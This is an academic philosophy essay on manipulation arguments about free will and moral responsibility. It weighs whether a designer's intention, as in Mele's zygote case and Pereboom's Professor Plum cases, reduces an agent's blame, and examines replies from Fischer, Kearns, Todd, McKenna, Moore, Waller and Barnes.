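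Light interference answers the complaint about agency, but it also makes it easier to blame Plum. McKenna, whom De Marco (2022) quotes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, suspects that neutral readers would revise their verdict once they saw how little the neuroscientists had to do. This is a difficulty for Pereboom, because heavy interference might excuse Plum by itself, and with light interference it is no longer clear that he has an excuse.

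In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that the neuroscientists do make a difference in the button case. In an example he takes from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intention from his brain and then decides to produce the nerve impulses that carry it out. Philosophers of action widely agree that the resulting movement isn't the man's own intentional action, because whether it happens is up to somebody else. Buckareff thinks the same is true of Plum's decision, even if the neuroscientists leave the work to a device, because the device would be carrying out their intentions. This reason doesn't apply to a machine with no designer, or to Diana, whose intention never comes between Ernie's deliberation and his act. If Buckareff is right, we can learn very little about designed agents from the button case.

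To test parity, then, the machine has to replace the neuroscientists in the programming case and program the infant Plum exactly as they would have. Pereboom would still say that the adult isn't responsible. But a compatibilist who excuses the programmed Plum because of the neuroscientists can reasonably disagree. Every infant gets its dispositions from somewhere, and this one got them from an unusual natural cause, which makes him rather like Bernie. Pereboom's "ad hoc" charge doesn't apply to this compatibilist, who hasn't added a clause about machines. So the experiment supports parity only for readers who already share Pereboom's verdict on the machine.

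### Natalie's storm and Liu's radio signals

A natural force, like the freak storm that would excuse Sally, can also change an adult. Suppose an electromagnetic storm makes a gentle woman called Natalie as ruthless as Chuck overnight, and she kills a neighbour. It is hard to blame her, though nobody meant her to kill. Philosophers usually count cases like this against manipulator-focused views, because there is no manipulator to explain why she is hard to blame.

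Xiaofei Liu argued in 2022 that such cases favour manipulator-focused views after all. In his main example, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine with no designer sends out at random. The signals give him his character and values and prompt him to think in particular ways. By chance, he ends up thinking like an ordinary person who meets the compatibilist conditions, and under the signals' influence he kills White. Liu says that this Plum does not differ relevantly from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, so a compatibilist should hold him responsible. A friend's provoking words can prompt a man to act without excusing him, and the machine's signals should be no different. A manipulator-focused theorist can then blame this Plum while still excusing one manipulated by people.

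Liu thinks that people who hold bypassing views, such as Mele, face a dilemma. If they excuse a Plum who receives his signals from a machine, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic universe and give up compatibilism. If they blame him, they must also blame a Plum who receives the same signals from a manipulator, because their views don't distinguish between people and machines.

De Marco replies that Liu fills in the story differently for each half of the dilemma. The signals can't be the only causes of Plum's thoughts, because thoughts that don't cause one another wouldn't count as reasoning. So we need to know how much the signals change. In a strong version, they suddenly replace values that had ruled out even a desire to kill White. This Plum meets Mele's conditions for an excuse, which De Marco rewords so that they don't mention a manipulator. Ordinary people don't undergo anything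 similar, so we can excuse him without excusing them. In a weak version, the signals have no more effect than a friend's remark. This Plum is responsible, and it isn't very hard to accept that he would be equally responsible if a person had sent the signals.

I think this reply succeeds against the dilemma. It also gives parity some support, because replacing the machine with a person doesn't change the verdict in either version. The strong version remains a problem for anyone who thinks that only manipulators can excuse an agent. But it concerns an adult who loses his old values overnight, and nothing like that happened to Ernie.

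De Marco's later variations are more relevant to design. He imagines a Plum who receives weak signals from the machine throughout his life, and another who receives the same kind of signals from a manipulator. If the signals match exactly, the two men could have all the same thoughts and commit the same murder, though only one was manipulated. Bypassing views imply the same verdict on both. De Marco is not sure what people will think about the manipulated man. Each push is mild, he keeps control of what he does, and advertisers already do something similar to all of us, but someone steered him towards a murder for decades. So the swap gives clear results for sudden changes and for mild nudges, but not for the case most like Ernie's.

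### What swapping the cause can hide

The method has a more general weakness. Pereboom replaces the manipulation with a machine, though he talks of subtracting it. If he only removed the neuroscientists from the button case, Plum wouldn't kill White, so there would be no murder to judge.

If Plum is innocent when a machine changes him, a manipulator's intention isn't necessary for an excuse, but it might still be enough for one. Suppose a university lets one student postpone an exam because she has flu, and another because his father has just died. The second postponement doesn't show that the flu made no difference to the first.

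To rule out the designer's intention as the relevant difference, Pereboom needs his claim that the best explanation of Plum's blamelessness in all four cases is that factors beyond his control determine what he does. He prefers this to a separate explanation for each case. This is a fair point, but it assumes that Plum is blameless in all four. Fischer doubts that, and he also doubts that determinism would be the best explanation of our considered verdicts. Someone who blames the ordinary Plum but excuses the programmed one needs to explain the difference, and the fact that somebody planned what the programmed Plum does is at least a candidate.

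If Plum deserves no blame when the machine programs him, he can't deserve even less when someone who wants White dead replaces the machine. His case therefore can't show whether a designer's intention partly reduces responsibility. Such an effect could show up only in someone who has some responsibility to lose, and Pereboom thinks there are no such people in a deterministic universe.

The swap might change other things besides the intention. Eddy Nahmias objected to Pereboom that we expect manipulators to persist. If Plum had been more altruistic, we assume the neuroscientists would have raised the dose, whereas nature wouldn't have compensated. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the equipment can't deliver more than fifteen units. If this makes anyone less sure that Plum is innocent, he reminds them that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that fifteen would be enough. The stipulation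 makes the comparison fairer, but a critic who thinks persistence is part of what makes manipulation an excuse will say that Pereboom has removed what mattered.

Ernie and Bernie are a cleaner comparison, because Bernie was conceived in the ordinary way, without Diana, and compatibilists don't regard ordinary conception as an excuse. If Diana's intention excuses Ernie even slightly, he should be less responsible than Bernie. But the two sides disagree about whether he is, so the comparison can't settle the matter without a further argument.

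### John and Mary

Fischer offers an argument that doesn't start by assuming anyone is blameless. John and Mary don't want a child, but their contraception fails and they have a son, Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie does A. Fischer assumes that the universe is deterministic and that Ernie meets whatever conditions compatibilists set. His parents' efforts not to have him clearly make no difference to Ernie's blame.

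Fischer then changes the parents' attitudes step by step. At first they want a baby, and then they also have detailed wishes about what the baby will be like. Next, they choose when to have sex because they believe the timing will ensure how Ernie behaves decades later. Finally, they intend their having sex to lead to his doing A. Fischer thinks Ernie's responsibility is the same throughout, because its basis is more "local" than his parents' plans. He adds a case in which a fertility clinic uses a random-number generator to decide which of two women receives a zygote, and a robot implants it in Mary. Fischer can't see how the adult would deserve anything different if Diana had implanted it instead, with detailed intentions for the child's future.

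These stories make a persuasive case that parents' hopes make no difference to their child's responsibility, but the intentions in them have less influence than Diana's did in Mele's version. John and Mary believe that their timing will settle what their son does, but Fischer doesn't give them Diana's ability to deduce it. In the clinic story, Diana implants a zygote that she didn't make, whereas Mele's Diana chose the zygote's atoms because of what the man would do. A critic could agree that an idle wish is irrelevant and still think that a wish matters if it determined Ernie's constitution.

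Fischer admits that the argument can also run the other way. If we start with Mele's story about Diana and feel that Ernie is innocent, we can conclude that John and Mary's son is innocent too. Fischer calls this a stalemate and says only that each story weakens the other. Both directions rely on the premise that the designer's intention makes no difference, which he accepts. Someone who rejects that premise can keep both reactions, blaming John and Mary's son and excusing Ernie. So the stories support treating the two alike only if there is some reason why a plan can't matter.

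### The remoteness principle

The reason is the principle that once the agent's own state is fixed, earlier causes add nothing to what he controls. Here "state" has to include how the agent developed, because Fischer, unlike Frankfurt, thinks that an agent's history matters. The principle also seems to fit a car, whose handling depends on its steering, its tyres and the road. Once these are fixed, it makes no further difference whether the manufacturer hoped that someone would race it.

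The principle depends on Diana affecting the act only through Ernie, not on the thirty years Fischer keeps mentioning. Pereboom seems right that the number of years between an intervention and an act doesn't matter in itself. Diana would still affect the act only through Ernie if she had finished making him, as an adult, a minute before the fraud and then left him alone.

As a claim about Ernie's abilities, this doesn't beg the question against people who think that relations to others affect responsibility. If Ernie had noticed a better reason to leave his neighbour's money alone, he would have responded to it as well as Bernie would, provided Diana was not standing by to intervene. This is a good answer to anyone who says her plan left him less able to govern himself.

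But parity is about blame, so we also have to assume that two people with equal abilities and understanding who do the same thing deserve equal blame. Someone who holds a manipulator-focused view denies this. We can't defend the assumption by saying that past events matter only through the traces they leave, because ownership can depend on events that left no mark on the thing owned. If a thief stole one of two identical watches thirty years ago, its present holder may not own it. Perhaps blame can also depend on events that left no trace.

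The defender of parity can reply that theft affects ownership for an obvious reason, that the person who lost the watch still has a claim to it, and can ask what the corresponding reason would be in Ernie's case. Blame seems to be a response to what someone did with the abilities he had, and Diana's plan changes neither what Ernie did nor the abilities he had. The critic therefore has to say why being part of someone else's plan should count in Ernie's favour when it made him no worse at seeing that fraud is wrong or at stopping himself.

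## If it makes no difference, are both agents responsible or neither?

If the defender of parity is right that Diana's plan changes nothing, then Ernie and Bernie deserve the same amount of blame, but that amount could be none. To decide whether they deserve any, we need a further judgement about one of the men, and the two sides in the debate about determinism make different judgements.

Incompatibilists start with Ernie:

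1. Ernie is not responsible for the fraud.
2. Ernie and Bernie are equally responsible.
3. So Bernie is not responsible.

If Bernie is a fair sample of the people in a deterministic universe, none of them is responsible for anything. Compatibilists start with Bernie:

1. Bernie is responsible for the fraud.
2. Ernie and Bernie are equally responsible.
3. So Ernie is responsible, and to the same degree.

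Both arguments are valid, and they share their second premise. The incompatibilist needs a reason to think Ernie innocent, and the compatibilist needs a reason to blame Bernie. Neither reason can already assume an answer to whether determinism excuses people. Most of us wouldn't ask about the laws of nature before blaming a man who defrauded his neighbour. An incompatibilist can reply that we would be assuming those laws left him a choice.

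### Why would Ernie be innocent?

Mele's original premise was that Ernie is not responsible "because of the way his zygote was produced in his deterministic universe". This could mean that he is excused by determinism, by Diana's manipulation, or by the two in combination, or it could leave open which of these excuses him. Kearns argues that the zygote argument fails on all four readings.

If determinism is what excuses Ernie, only people who are already incompatibilists will accept the premise, and they don't need the argument.

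On the reading that best fits Mele's wording, determinism and manipulation together excuse Ernie. If both are needed, Bernie lacks the excuse, because nobody manipulated him, and the no-difference premise is false. If determinism is enough without manipulation, the combination isn't what excuses Ernie, and the Ernie premise is false. An incompatibilist might say that either factor alone is enough to excuse him, but she would then have to show that manipulation can excuse someone without determinism.

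To examine that claim, Kearns moves Diana to an indeterministic universe. She builds the zygote so that every few seconds there is a small chance that Ernie will become incapacitated. He will do everything she has planned unless that happens, and it never does. Suppose we judge that this Ernie is innocent. Mele defended the no-difference premise on the grounds that the past and the laws settle both men's lives, but here they don't settle Ernie's. He might be innocent because he is somebody's tool. Ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not, so whatever excuses him may not excuse them.

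If either reading that mentions Diana is correct, Ernie has an excuse that Bernie lacks, so parity is false. An incompatibilist who wants to extend Ernie's innocence to Bernie therefore can't attribute any of it to Diana.

On the remaining reading, we start from the intuition that Ernie is innocent and work out the reason later. Kearns replies that the intuition should then hold in other stories about determined agents, including those where the manipulation is missing or goes wrong. In one of his stories, Ernie discovers that Diana made him and carries out her plan because he is grateful to her. In another, she makes a slight mistake, so Ernie finds out about the plan, rebels and lives an entirely different life. Kearns thinks that only a committed incompatibilist would call these men unfree. Our reaction to Mele's Ernie therefore seems to depend on the plan being secret and successful.

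An incompatibilist can say that we misjudge the rebel. The past and the laws of nature settled his rebellion as firmly as they would have settled his obedience, and we may think him free only because he escaped from Diana. This reply is reasonable, but if a story can mislead us into thinking that a determined man is free, Mele's story might also mislead us into thinking that one is not.

### Todd's modified argument

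Patrick Todd answers Fischer and Kearns by dropping the "because" clause from the premise, as Mele later did, so that the premise is only that Ernie isn't responsible. He asks readers to think of the last person who seriously harmed them, and to imagine learning that the act was the inevitable result of a plan that someone set in motion before that person was born. Many people feel they should then stop blaming the person who harmed them. Todd's *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) discusses whether the planner may blame that person, which is a separate question about the blamer.

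The change avoids Kearns's objections to the readings that name an explanation, since the premise no longer names one. That seems legitimate, because a doctor can know that a patient is ill before she knows the cause. But if the symptoms disappear whenever the patient stops taking a certain medicine, she has good reason to suspect the medicine. Kearns's stories suggest that the agent seems less innocent when the plan fails, which is a reason to suspect that the plan produces the feeling of innocence. So Todd still has to explain why that feeling is evidence about Bernie, whose life nobody planned.

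Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, offers a different kind of support by asking why Diana, if she really gave Ernie free will, isn't worried that he won't use it as she would like. Todd thinks her calm shows that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise, and that this is arguably easier to see than that he isn't responsible. The argument also doesn't depend on Diana having designed Ernie, since someone who knew the whole past and all the laws of Bernie's universe could be just as calm about Bernie.

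This makes Ernie innocent only if responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise, and many compatibilists think it doesn't. They rely on Frankfurt's example, in which Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if he is about to fail. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible although he could not have avoided shooting Smith. Todd accepts that his argument makes it important for compatibilists to deny that responsibility requires this freedom.

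### Is less blame enough?

Todd (2011), in *A new approach to manipulation arguments*, thinks incompatibilists don't need to argue that the manipulated agent deserves no blame at all. If an agent meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed and still deserves less blame than those conditions imply, the conditions have left something out. And if the designer makes no difference to responsibility, Bernie deserves less blame too.

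Hannah Tierney (2013), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, replies that Todd's argument helps compatibilists, because once responsibility comes in degrees, they are better placed to answer the original argument as well. They can say that manipulation reduces responsibility without removing it. Someone who feels uneasy about blaming Ernie may be responding only to that reduction.

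Khoury (2014) discusses this exchange in *Manipulation and mitigation*, and a passage that Moore (2024) quotes from him in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* points to a less conciliatory answer. Compatibilists think that some deterministic process is sufficient for responsible agency. Khoury sees no reason why a manipulator couldn't bring about that same process, and if it is sufficient, it doesn't matter who or what brought it about. If the process is sufficient for full responsibility, manipulation could not even reduce it. This argument has the same gap as Watson's, because a compatibilist who thinks designers matter would not agree that the process is sufficient regardless of its source.

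The exchange leaves it unclear whom Ernie is supposed to be less responsible than. Suppose a reader feels that he deserves less blame than an ordinary fraudster. If she has someone like Bernie in mind, her feeling contradicts parity, so it can't show that Bernie's responsibility is reduced. Todd's argument works only if she feels that Ernie deserves less blame than someone would in a universe without determinism, or less than compatibilists say he does. Her feeling may not be that specific, because a story about a designer naturally makes us compare the man who has one with people who don't.

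### Luck instead of determinism

The original argument is invalid, as Mickelson charges, even with the "because" clause. That clause is about how Ernie's zygote came about, and neither premise includes the claim that determinism excuses him. So the premises support at most what she calls "incompossibilism", the view that determinism and responsibility can't occur together, and not the stronger view that determinism takes responsibility away. Incompossibilism would also be true if responsibility were impossible for some reason unrelated to determinism.

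Mickelson thinks that an argument for the stronger view has to have this form:

1. Some feature of Ernie's story deprives him of responsibility.
2. That feature is F.
3. F is also present in any ordinary deterministic universe.
4. So, because of F, nobody in an ordinary deterministic universe is responsible.

The premise that identifies F is the difficult one. An incompatibilist could support it with an independent argument that determinism rules out responsibility, but the argument would then not need Ernie's story. Mickelson concludes that the incompatibilist has to show that F is the best explanation of Ernie's innocence.

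Mickelson's own candidate for F is constitutive luck, the same luck in one's character that Cyr discusses. She draws on Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, which holds that a truly responsible agent must have created his own nature from nothing. No one, not even God, could do this, whether or not the laws are deterministic. On this account, Ernie's constitutive luck excuses him, and the determinism in Mele's story only helps us see that luck by letting us trace the fraud back, step by step, to a zygote he had no control over. Mickelson notes that Neil Levy reaches a similar explanation of other manipulation stories without relying on Strawson.

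Mickelson has since maintained the charge in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*. She says the literature on free will appears to contain no logically viable argument for the stronger view that doesn't beg the question.

The luck explanation fits parity well, since neither Ernie nor Bernie made himself. But it also applies to far more people than Mele's argument was about. If luck in one's nature is enough to excuse, it excuses people in every possible universe, so libertarians can't accept it. Compatibilists have a reason to reject it too, since everyone's first responsible act comes from a character they didn't create. And luck is no better than determinism at explaining why people excuse Ernie more readily than Bernie, because the two men are equally subject to both.

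### McKenna's hard-line reply

Some compatibilists accept parity and say that Ernie is responsible. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, recommends such hard-line replies wherever they are viable, even though they seem harder to believe than soft-line replies. He says that if a manipulated agent doesn't quite meet a compatibilist's conditions for responsibility, the compatibilist should amend the story so that the agent does, and then say that the agent is responsible. Otherwise an opponent will make the same amendment and raise the objection again.

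McKenna applies this approach to Pereboom's cases about Professor Plum. Pereboom starts with a Plum whom neuroscientists manipulate directly, judges him innocent, and extends that judgment case by case to an ordinary Plum in a deterministic universe. McKenna starts with the ordinary Plum, who had a normal moral upbringing and can feel remorse or "delicious pride" about killing White. He argues that someone undecided about determinism should say it isn't clear that this Plum is innocent. If none of the cases differs from the next in any relevant way, she should say the same about the manipulated Plum. McKenna doesn't claim to have shown that the manipulated Plum is responsible. Pereboom's argument requires that the manipulated Plum is innocent, so McKenna only needs to cast doubt on that.

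Pereboom replied to an earlier version of this argument by distinguishing two kinds of undecided person. One is sure that no further inquiry could settle the matter, and would remain undecided about every case. The other is still looking for considerations that might settle it, and Pereboom thinks the manipulation cases provide one. McKenna agrees that the second person's view is the relevant one, and that these cases should move her a little towards incompatibilism. But he thinks other considerations move her back, including that the manipulated Plum has as rich a mental life as anyone she knows.

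McKenna also appeals to a real case. Ann's childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She grew up believing that a person should live life to the full, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. Most people would hold Ann responsible for how she lives, although she didn't choose the experience that formed her. Pereboom can't agree, and he admits that this is a drawback of his view, though he can still celebrate what she has achieved. But nobody set out to shape Ann, so someone who thinks designers matter would expect us to hold her responsible and excuse Ernie. Her case therefore supports holding Ernie responsible only if parity is true.

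Parity alone doesn't determine how to weigh these reactions. Suppose a reader is eighty per cent confident that Bernie deserves blame and only thirty per cent confident that Ernie does. If she is certain of parity, she must be equally confident about both, but her confidence could settle at thirty per cent, eighty per cent or somewhere in between. She could also take the gap as a reason to doubt parity.

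McKenna gives a reason for staying closer to the figure for Bernie. We learned to use the concept of responsibility among ordinary people, so our judgements about them should be more reliable than our judgements about victims of neuroscientists. This is sensible, but Pereboom can reply that we may be confident in ordinary judgements only because we don't see the causes of ordinary behaviour, which his stories are meant to reveal.

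McKenna also says, in response to Todd, that he can accept that manipulation cases mitigate blame while denying that this is decisive. But much of what he concedes concerns how sure we should be that Ernie is to blame, rather than how much blame Ernie deserves. A reader can become less sure that Ernie is to blame without concluding that he is less to blame, just as a juror who doubts that a man stole a thousand pounds doesn't think he stole five hundred.

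McKenna is bolder about Ernie than about Plum. Except for how and why Diana made his zygote, Ernie's life is like those of many real people whom we judge fairly reliably. McKenna thinks a compatibilist can therefore say outright that Ernie is responsible.

### The agent's own perspective

Defenders of the hard line often ask us to take a manipulated agent's point of view. Moore quotes Sofia Jeppsson's example of a hologram doctor in a television series. An engineer programmed the Doctor, and the program ultimately determines what he does. But viewers see him face decisions and weigh his reasons, and while they share his point of view they don't feel that he isn't responsible. Jeppsson suggests that we take Plum's point of view in the same way.

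Moore objects that compatibilists must also accept the outside view. Plum does weigh his reasons, but factors beyond his control determine how he weighs them. McKenna has said he would be content with a stalemate between the two perspectives, because the burden of proof is on the incompatibilist. Moore replies that a stalemate would still favour libertarians, who deny that such factors determine our choices. But this reply concerns which theory is most attractive overall, and Moore allows that libertarianism has problems of its own. It doesn't show that the factors excuse Plum, which is what compatibilists deny.

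Moore also compares Plum with a man who hallucinates. If a scientist stimulates Plum's brain so that he seems to be walking on a beach when he is really in an operating chair, we trust an outside observer's view over his. Moore thinks we should do the same when Plum feels that he has freely decided to kill White. The comparison is weak, because the man in the chair has a false belief about where he is. Ernie correctly believes that he considered his neighbour's savings and the risk of getting caught, and then decided to go ahead. He would be mistaken if he also believed that nothing had settled his decision in advance, but compatibilists have never said that responsibility requires a decision of that kind.

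Another objection is that we feel in control only because we can't see what our brains are doing. Moore tells a story about a bear cub who stands up tall and thinks she has frightened off a wolf, when the wolf ran from the mother bear behind her. But the cub's standing up had no effect on the wolf, whereas the fraud would not have happened without Ernie's deliberation.

Moore imagines a Plum who can observe his own neurons. This Plum watches the scientist's signal lower his oxytocin and feels his thoughts turn selfish as the level drops. Moore finds it clear that this Plum isn't responsible. Jeppsson, discussing a similar Plum, thinks he would still have to make up his mind, so his reasons would remain in the foreground. Moore grants in a note that his argument threatens any theory on which brain processes beyond our control completely produce our mental states, whether or not the laws are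 deterministic. So even if the case shows that Plum is innocent, it doesn't show that determinism is the reason.

### From the arm to the brain

Moore's main argument against the hard line starts with a case in which Plum is plainly innocent. A scientist who wants White dead attaches a device to Plum's arm. When she presses a button, his muscles contract and his finger pulls the trigger, to his bewilderment. He is just as innocent if she puts the device in the motor neurons that control the arm. Moore then has her move it to his cerebral cortex, where the signal makes him reason selfishly and want to kill White, and at the same time sets off the motor neurons that make him shoot. Moore says that the scientist is doing the same thing as before in a different part of Plum's body, so if he was innocent then, he should be innocent now. This last version is more or less Pereboom's case of the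 neuroscientists and the button.

As Moore describes it, the cortex case is flawed because the signal produces both Plum's desire and his movement, so the desire may play no part in the killing. His finger would have moved even if he had felt horror instead. A hard-liner can excuse Plum for that reason, but the same excuse doesn't apply to Ernie, whose deliberation produces his act.

A more gradual version avoids this problem. The scientist moves back along the causal chain one neuron at a time, and at some points her signal gives Plum more of what compatibilists require:

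- Plum suddenly forms an intention to kill White, with no desire or deliberation behind it.
- He has the desire and selfish reasons for acting on it, but the scientist has suppressed his moral reasoning.
- His moral reasoning works, but his strengthened selfish reasons outweigh it.
- He also wants to be the kind of person who wants to kill White.

Many hard-liners would say that Plum is responsible by the end of the list. Moore finds it hard to believe that one more electrical intervention could make him responsible. He adds that hard-liners disagree about when Plum becomes responsible, which should make them less confident that he ever does.

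The steps may be small, but they add up. Children also gradually acquire the abilities that matter for responsibility, with no single day on which they become responsible. Disagreement about where to draw a line doesn't cast much doubt on cases far from it, since people who disagree about when evening begins still agree that it is dark at midnight. A hard-liner can say that Plum's responsibility grows as his own reasoning comes to determine whether he shoots.

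Maria Sekatskaya constructs a series of cases that goes in the opposite direction. In the first, a colleague tells Plum something that makes him want to kill White, and he does it. In the second, a neuroscientist pretends to be the colleague and tells him the same thing. In later cases, the neuroscientist makes him hallucinate the conversation, then gives him a false memory of it, and finally produces the desire directly. Plum seems responsible in the first case, and no step seems to change that.

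Moore says that at worst the two series cancel out, and he offers a test to decide between them. Under this test, an agent isn't responsible if forces beyond his control completely cause him to act. So Plum isn't responsible even in the colleague's case if the conversation and his deterministic brain guaranteed the murder. But a compatibilist rejects this test, since it implies that no one is responsible in a deterministic universe.

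Without the test, Moore's series proves too much. The scientist's starting point could move back from Plum's cortex to his auditory nerve, and then to somebody talking to him. If moving the starting point back never makes Plum responsible, a man whose colleague persuades him to commit murder is as innocent as a man whose arm a machine has jerked. Moore would accept this conclusion if the persuasion were certain to work, but his reason would be the test.

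Moore's series ends with an adult whose brain the scientist stimulates shortly before he acts. Extending the series to Ernie requires the further claim that it doesn't matter if the influence came thirty years earlier, and extending it from Ernie to Bernie requires parity. Hard-liners like McKenna grant both, so they have to object before the argument reaches Diana. They have to say that Plum becomes responsible somewhere between the case where his arm is jerked and the case where he has thought the murder through, most naturally at the point where he would not have fired if he had seen better reason not to.

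## Can the intention by itself lower the agent's responsibility?

The hard-line reply is that Ernie is as blameworthy as Bernie, but many people find it difficult to blame him that much. A compatibilist who shares their reluctance can excuse Ernie, wholly or in part, as long as the excuse does not also apply to Bernie. Only manipulator-focused views allow this, because the two men differ only in their relation to Diana.

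A drawback of these views is that they cannot excuse Natalie, whom a storm made ruthless, because nobody manipulated her. De Marco and Cyr report that defenders are often happy to accept this. Many of the views are also only hinted at, as in Lycan's remark that manipulated people are puppets. Robyn Repko Waller in 2014 and Eric Christian Barnes in 2015 offered more detailed versions, which explain the agent's reduced responsibility mainly by the designer's intention.

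### Waller's principle

Waller calls her principle T*. In paraphrase, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than he otherwise would if:

1. another agent effectively intends that he do it;
2. that other agent intervenes and so brings it about that he does it;
3. he did not intentionally cause the other agent to have this intention.

The third condition covers people who arrange their own manipulation. A burglar who fears losing his nerve might pay a hypnotist to make sure he goes through with the job. The hypnotist then intends the burglary, but that shouldn't make us more lenient toward the burglar.

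An intention is "effective" in a weak sense if the intended act comes about, and in a strong sense if the person with the intention also brings the act about intentionally. Suppose Diana's hand slips as she assembles the zygote, and by a fluke this produces exactly the constitution she intended. Her intention is effective in the weak sense but probably not in the strong one.

Waller doesn't insist on either reading. She imagines a fertility specialist so scatterbrained that the people she designs do what she intended only five per cent of the time. Readers who think the specialist's successes are too lucky to be intentional can adopt the strong reading. But Ernie's blame would then depend on how competent his maker was, although he would be the same man with the same thoughts either way.

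Mele's Diana is perfectly competent, so both readings give the same result for Ernie and Bernie:

| Condition | Ernie | Bernie |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent effectively intends the fraud | Met: Diana intends it as a means to her event, and it happens | Not met: nobody else intended it |
| That agent brings it about by intervening | Met: she assembles the zygote | Not met: his parents conceived him, but with no such aim |
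| He did not cause the agent to intend it | Met: he did not exist when she formed the intention | Met trivially: there was no such intention |

So T* implies that Ernie deserves less blame than he otherwise would. Bernie deserves as much blame as Ernie otherwise would, so Parity is false if Bernie deserves any blame.

Under T*, the reduction in what Ernie deserves could be tiny or total. Mele's no-difference premise rules out only a significant difference, and Waller accepts that she needs a further argument to show that this one is significant.

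T* is attractive partly because it doesn't mention determinism. Cyr argues in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* that a suitably modified manipulation story threatens every libertarian account too. If manipulated people can seem innocent whether or not the laws are deterministic, it makes sense to look for an explanation in the manipulation.

### Why Diana has to do something

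Waller later added the condition about intervening to her principle because of cases like Frankfurt's, in which Black stands ready to make Jones shoot Smith but never has to. Black intends the shooting, and it happens. Yet Jones seems fully to blame, since he would have deliberated and fired in the same way without Black. The second condition gives the right result because Black never intervenes.

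Waller says the same about a Diana who only looks on. She finds an ordinary zygote, works out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who does A, and leaves it alone because she wants the event that A will cause. Waller thinks this Ernie deserves as much blame as he would if Diana had no wishes about him. In T*, intervening includes what someone does and its consequences, but not what she refrains from doing.

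Strictly, Waller thinks that an intention can lower responsibility only if the designer acts on it. Intervening without such an intention isn't enough, since T* doesn't apply to Kearns's Diana, who assembles a zygote with no plan for it. Once the designer has acted on her intention, she needn't do anything more. De Marco and Cyr point out that T* still applies if she dies as soon as she has finished.

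Intervention clearly matters in Frankfurt's example, because if Black had stepped in, Jones would have come to shoot Smith in a different way, perhaps not through his own reasoning at all. It is harder to see why intervention matters for Ernie. Suppose one Diana leaves a suitable zygote alone but would have altered it if it had been unsuitable, while another Diana assembles an identical zygote. Both know what the resulting man will do, want him to do it, and would not have allowed a different result. He comes to commit the fraud in the same way in both stories, but T* reduces his blame only when Diana assembles the zygote. The difference between doing something and letting it happen may affect what Diana deserves, but T* implies that it affects what Ernie deserves.

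### Barnes on creativity

Barnes thinks manipulation reduces freedom, and responsibility with it, by reducing creativity. He counts an idea as creative if the person did not get it from his community. Under his Potential Creativity Condition, someone does a thing freely only if there is at least one nearby possible world in which he acts in a way his community has not communicated to him. A nearby possible world can be the actual world or a way things might have gone that differs from it only in certain limited respects.

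Most people easily meet this condition. A man who copies a swindle from a newspaper story can still be free, because he might easily have done something that nobody had suggested to him.

For Barnes, a community communicates an act to someone when one of its members grasps the idea of the act, intends that person to grasp it, and does something that serves to transmit it. Barnes counts Diana as a member of Ernie's community because she directly shapes how Ernie will think and behave. She has the idea of the fraud, intends Ernie to have it, and makes the zygote accordingly. If this is communication, Ernie got the idea from her, while Bernie came up with it himself. Only Bernie then meets the condition, so only he is fully free. The condition also gives the expected result for Jones, since Black does nothing that could transmit an idea to him.

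De Marco and Cyr don't see how Diana communicates anything by altering a zygote. Barnes wants his definition to exclude some ways of getting people to have ideas, such as dropping hints and waiting for them to work it out. If dropping hints isn't communication, assembling atoms seems even less like it. Likewise, a mother who moves to a fishing village hoping her son will think of going to sea has not told him to become a sailor.

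They also question how Barnes selects the nearby worlds. These worlds are supposed to differ in ways that could affect whether Ernie commits the crime, and whether Diana has a plan for him is surely one such difference. In a world where she has no plan, nobody communicates the fraud to Ernie, so he acts creatively there and meets the condition after all. Barnes could refuse to count such worlds, but he would need a reason to treat Diana's plan as fixed when other things that affect the fraud can vary.

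Even if we set aside both objections, it isn't clear that Ernie lacks creativity in a sense that matters for blame. He notices the neighbour's savings, sees how he could get at them, and works out the details by the same steps as Bernie. Diana had the idea first, but Ernie never heard it from her, and he had to do all the thinking Bernie did to arrive at it.

### When the plan goes wrong

Both T* and Barnes's condition apply to the particular act that the manipulator had in mind. De Marco and Cyr test this feature with three variations on the story of Sally, the kind woman whom psychologists turn into a killer overnight:

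- **Extra Killing:** Another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of George's body. She is now the sort of person who leaves no witnesses, so she kills Henry as well. The psychologists planned only as far as George's death and could not have foreseen this one.
- **Wrong Killing:** The psychologists are not very good at their work, and Sally kills Henry instead of George.
- **Wrong Manipulee:** The psychologists mean to make a woman called Hallie kill her neighbour Steve. They have the wrong address, so they alter Sally instead, and she kills George.

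Anyone who excuses Sally in the original story will probably excuse her in these stories too. But nobody else intended these killings or communicated the idea of them to Sally, so she has no excuse under either Waller's principle or Barnes's condition.

A fourth story adds indeterminism. The psychologists give Sally Chuck's values and hope that she will kill George, but they can't guarantee it. Until she decides, she could still kill George's son instead. Under T*, she is less to blame if she kills George but not if she kills the son, although the psychologists did exactly the same thing to her in both cases. If they had intended her to kill somebody in George's household, T* would make her less to blame whichever of the two she killed. It is strange that her blame depends on how specific their plan was.

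De Marco and Cyr consider a revised view, on which the better an act fits the manipulator's intention, the less responsible the manipulated person is for it. Killing Henry fits a plan to kill George fairly well, so Sally would be partly excused. But the fit is much worse in Wrong Manipulee, where both the killer and the victim are the wrong people, and Sally seems no more to blame. If the psychologists had intended to make someone bake a pie for her neighbour and turned her into a murderer by mistake, the murder would not fit their intention at all, but she would seem just as innocent.

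A defender of T* can reasonably reply to all these stories that T* describes one way in which people come to deserve less blame, without ruling out others. She can excuse Sally in every version because the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities and destroyed her values, and apply T* only to designed agents like Ernie. De Marco and Cyr agree that a bypassing view can handle these stories. The combined view is less simple, but it is consistent. However, Sally then no longer gives us much reason to accept T*, so the support has to come from cases of design.

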